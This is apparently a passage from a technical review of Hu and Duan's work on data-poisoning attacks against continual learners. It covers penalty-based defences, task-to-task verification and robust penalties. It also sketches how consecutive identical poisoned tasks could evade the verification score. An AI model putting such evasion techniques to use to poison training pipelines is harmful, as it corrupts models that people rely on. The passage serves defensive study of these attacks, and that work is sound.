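$$w_t \in \arg\min_{w}\Big\{L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\Big\}.$$

Here $L_t$ is the average loss on the data the learner receives, and $H_t$ (a penalty matrix, not the Hessian) determines how strongly moving in each direction is penalized. The learner has no protection when $H_t$ is zero, and the model is frozen when it is infinite. In EWC, the penalty is built from the curvature of earlier tasks.

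The attacker sees the current model and the current data, and adds a perturbation $\eta_t$ with an expected squared size of at most $M$. The defender wants to minimise the excess risk, which is the loss over all tasks so far minus the lowest loss that any single set of weights could achieve. The game is therefore

$$\min_{H_t}\;\max_{\eta_t}\;\mathcal R_t(w_t)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb E\lVert\eta_t\rVert^2\le M .$$

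Neither side can solve this exactly, because neither has the data of old tasks. Hu and Duan therefore approximate the risk with a second-order expansion, like the one used earlier for the harm from moving the weights. Under this approximation, an attacker that adds only zero-mean noise does best by putting its whole noise budget into the direction of the data that moves the weights most harmfully. This does much more damage than spreading the same amount of noise evenly.

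They classify attacks by three properties:

- **Frequency.** A frequent attack poisons a fixed share of all tasks. An infrequent one poisons a fixed number, however long the sequence becomes.
- **Size.** An unbounded attack has a budget $M$ that grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. A bounded one may also grow, but more slowly than that.
- **Shift.** A shifted attack changes the data on average, for instance by making every target too high. A non-shifted one adds noise that averages to zero.

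A defence succeeds, in their sense, if the excess risk goes to zero as the number of tasks grows.

| Frequency | Size | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | bounded | shifted | no guarantee possible |
| Frequent | unbounded | either | no guarantee possible |
| Infrequent | unbounded | either | converges with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent | bounded | not shifted | converges, faster with a robust penalty |

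### Why a false shift can defeat every penalty

The negative result, their Theorem 3.1, is that on some learning problems no method of this class can guarantee convergence against either attack in the first two rows. This holds even if every honest task comes from the same distribution, the easiest case for a continual learner.

The proof needs only one weight. Suppose each task provides a noisy measurement $y_t$ of a true value $w^*$. The penalty makes the new estimate a weighted average of the old estimate and the new measurement:

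$$w_t = c_t\,w_{t-1} + (1-c_t)(y_t+\eta_t),$$

where $c_t$ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the strength of the penalty. If the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every measurement, the average error after $T$ tasks is

$$\Delta + P\,(w_0-w^*-\Delta),\qquad P = c_1c_2\cdots c_T .$$

$P$ is the share of the starting value $w_0$ that remains in the final estimate. In the table, the true value is 1, the learner starts at 0 and the attacker adds 0.5.

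| $P$ | Average estimate, clean data | Average estimate, attacked data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A learner that is right on clean data takes on the attacker's full error when attacked. Making it resist the attack also leaves part of its initial error in place when the data is clean. With $P = 1/3$ the two errors happen to cancel, but choosing that value would require knowing the attack in advance.

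If an attacker adds 0.5 to measurements of 1, the results look exactly like genuine measurements of 1.5, so a penalty that blocks the malicious shift must also block the genuine one. Pawlak and colleagues' blurred task raises a similar difficulty, since a supplier's photographs might be blurred for innocent reasons.

Averaging reduces non-shifted noise. If the learner forgets its starting value, the weights of the $T$ measurements in the final estimate add up to 1. Equal weights give the lowest variance, which is the noise variance divided by $T$. With noise of variance 100 in each of 100 tasks, the final variance is 1. With variance 400 in each of 400 tasks, it is still 1, so more tasks don't help if the attacker raises the noise variance in proportion to their number.

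The proof assumes that the attacker poisons every task, so it is narrower than the theorem's wording suggests. For penalties fixed in advance, the argument extends to an attacker who poisons only a share $p$ of the tasks. By choosing the tasks with the greatest weight in the final estimate, this attacker can still cause an average error of at least $p\Delta$. The argument doesn't extend directly to a defender who reacts to the data, for instance by rejecting suspicious tasks. Such a defender may do better than fixed penalties when only a minority of tasks are poisoned.

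### Comparing each task with the one before

If attacks are infrequent, the operator can tolerate rejecting some tasks. A simple test would reject any task that moves the weights a long way, but it would also reject legitimate tasks that correct the damage from an earlier attack, because they move the weights just as far.

Task-to-task verification combines the last two updates so that the effect of everything before them cancels. With many weights, the calculation uses the curvature and penalty matrices of both tasks. In the one-weight case, if $u_t = w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the latest update, the score reduces to

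$$\left|\frac{u_t}{1-c_t}-\frac{c_{t-1}\,u_{t-1}}{1-c_{t-1}}\right| = |y_t-y_{t-1}| ,$$

where the $y$ values now include any poison. The score is therefore just the disagreement between the two latest measurements.

Suppose the true value is 1, but an earlier attack has left the estimate at 3, and the learner gives equal weight to its old estimate and each new measurement.

| Task | Measurement | Estimate | Update | Score |
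|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 3 → 2 | −1 | – |
| Honest | 1 | 2 → 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Poisoned | 5 | 1.5 → 3.25 | +1.75 | 4 |

The second honest task gets a score of 0 even though the estimate is still changing, while the poisoned task gets a clearly higher score. A high score doesn't show which of the two tasks is bad, so the algorithm discards both and restores the weights and penalty saved before they were learned.

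#### The convergence theorem

Hu and Duan prove that this works for linear regression with squared loss. They assume that one set of true weights fits all tasks, that noise not caused by the attacker is independent with a known variance $\sigma^2$, and that the attacker alters only the targets. They also assume that every direction of the weights appears in a fixed share of the tasks. The penalty is the sum of the earlier tasks' curvatures plus a small constant, which corresponds to EWC in this setting.

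With $K$ poisoned tasks out of $T$, the final excess risk is of order $K^2/(\epsilon T)$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed probability of any false alarm on honest tasks. For fixed $K$ and $\epsilon$, the risk goes to zero as $T$ grows. A detected attack does no lasting harm, and an undetected one must be small enough for later honest tasks to dilute it.

The threshold is very lenient because the guarantee covers honest noise of any distribution. With one weight, one measurement per task, 100 tasks and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the threshold is 63 times the standard deviation of the noise. For normally distributed noise, about 5 times the standard deviation would be enough. Hu and Duan give a tighter threshold for noise that rarely takes extreme values.

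The following values of the bound use the same one-weight case, leave out the small constant and count only the part caused by attacks.

| Tasks | Poisoned tasks | Bound on the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | $0.2\,\sigma^2$ |
| 100 | 10 | $20\,\sigma^2$ |
| 10,000 | 10 | $0.2\,\sigma^2$ |

With 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, the bound is 20 times the expected squared error of a single honest measurement, which is too loose to be useful. The bound is useful only when the number of poisoned tasks is well below the square root of the total.

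The proof also seems to miss attacks in which consecutive poisoned tasks cancel each other's contributions to the score, since it covers only what a single poisoned task contributes. For example, two consecutive measurements of 5 agree perfectly and score 0. The published algorithm also lacks the stored model it needs to check the next task after a rollback. On a plain reading, if it received three identical poisoned tasks in a row, it would discard the first, accept the second unchecked and find that the third agrees with the second. A supplier who provides several consecutive stages could carry out this attack.

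#### The tests on images

Hu and Duan randomly split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks of 500 images and poisoned ten of the tasks. They flagged a task if its score exceeded 2.5 times the average of the previous five, rather than using the theorem's threshold. On CIFAR-100, they trained only a linear layer on the features of a frozen, pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch.

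The method caught all ten attacks on both datasets, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of a run without an attack. Unprotected EWC and iCaRL, which replays stored examples, learned more slowly. On CIFAR-100, the attacks were hard to detect from test accuracy alone. Hu and Duan don't report a false alarm rate.

These attacks were very large. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 features of every image in a poisoned task. The squared size of this change is 38.4 million per task, over 19,000 times the budget in the paper's own experiment with bounded noise. Someone who supplies images also couldn't directly add a constant to a network's internal features. The experiments show that the score reacts to an extreme shift, but not how small a shift it can detect.

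The random split also makes consecutive honest tasks resemble each other, because every task is a sample of the same classes. In class-incremental learning, each task brings new classes, so the best weights change every time, which could raise the score without any attack.

Exact verification also requires memory for about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights. The linear layer for CIFAR-100 has about 77,000 weights, so it needs nearly 18 billion numbers. On CIFAR-10, Hu and Duan kept only the diagonal of the Hessian, which reduces the requirement to a small multiple of $p$.

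### Noise in every task

If the attacker may have poisoned every task, rejecting suspicious ones could leave nothing to learn from. Bounded noise that averages to zero eventually cancels out, but the attacker can slow learning by concentrating the noise where the model is most sensitive.

In the linear model, let $\gamma_j$ measure how much each task's data reveals about direction $j$ of the weights. A direction with a small $\gamma_j$ is one that the data measures poorly. With the EWC-like penalty, the risk after many tasks is roughly

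$$\max_j\frac{M}{T\gamma_j}+\sum_j\frac{\sigma^2}{T\gamma_j},$$

so the worst-measured direction determines how much harm the attacker can do.

The robust defence instead sets the penalty separately in each direction. It finds the directions the attacker would want to use and adjusts their penalties until noise affects all of those directions equally, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another. The operator has to know the attacker's budget but not which tasks are poisoned, because the calculation treats every task as poisoned.

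If all $k$ directions are in this protected group, the risk becomes roughly

$$\frac{M+k\sigma^2}{T\left(\sum_j f_j\sqrt{\gamma_j}\right)^2},$$

where $f_j$ is direction $j$'s share of the remaining error. Both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/T$, so the improvement is a constant factor.

Its size depends on how the remaining error is divided between directions. For two directions with $\gamma$ of 1 and 0.04, 100 tasks, $M = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the EWC-like penalty gives a bound of 2.76. The robust penalty gives 0.33 if the remaining error is split equally, but 3.0 if it is all in the poorly measured direction. Error probably tends to remain in that direction because the learner corrects it most slowly there, so the practical gain may be much smaller than the formulas suggest.

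The theorem also makes the strong assumptions that all tasks share the same principal directions and that the protected group and the shares of the error both stabilize over time.

In a simulation with 8 weights, 10 tasks and 500 repetitions, the robust penalty reduced the error faster than the EWC-like penalty. On the frozen CIFAR-100 features, with every task poisoned, the model with the robust penalty also learned faster and lost less accuracy than the model with EWC.

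iCaRL did worst in that last test, although it had done better than EWC when attacks were rare. Hu and Duan suggest that clean stored examples hold the model back when a single task is shifted, but that without a penalty it overreacts to noise aimed at its most sensitive features. Their version of iCaRL stored only five images per class, and they don't test a combination of replay and a robust penalty.

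### Outside the theory

Hu and Duan leave replay to future work, so none of their theorems apply to a learner with a memory buffer or a generator. The linear analysis is a fair approximation for a linear layer on frozen features, and for very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. For a network whose features change substantially, the only support is the CIFAR-10 experiment with ten attacks.

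The guarantees also do not measure forgetting in the usual sense. All tasks in the convergence proofs share the same true weights, so an honest task never conflicts with an old one. Evron and colleagues' worst-case results show that honest tasks can cause severe forgetting even when one set of weights fits them all, if some tasks leave directions undetermined. Hu and Duan rule this out by requiring every direction to keep appearing in the data. Low excess risk over all tasks also does not protect each one. An attack on one task among 100 could ruin that task while barely changing the total, and a backdoor might not change the total at all.
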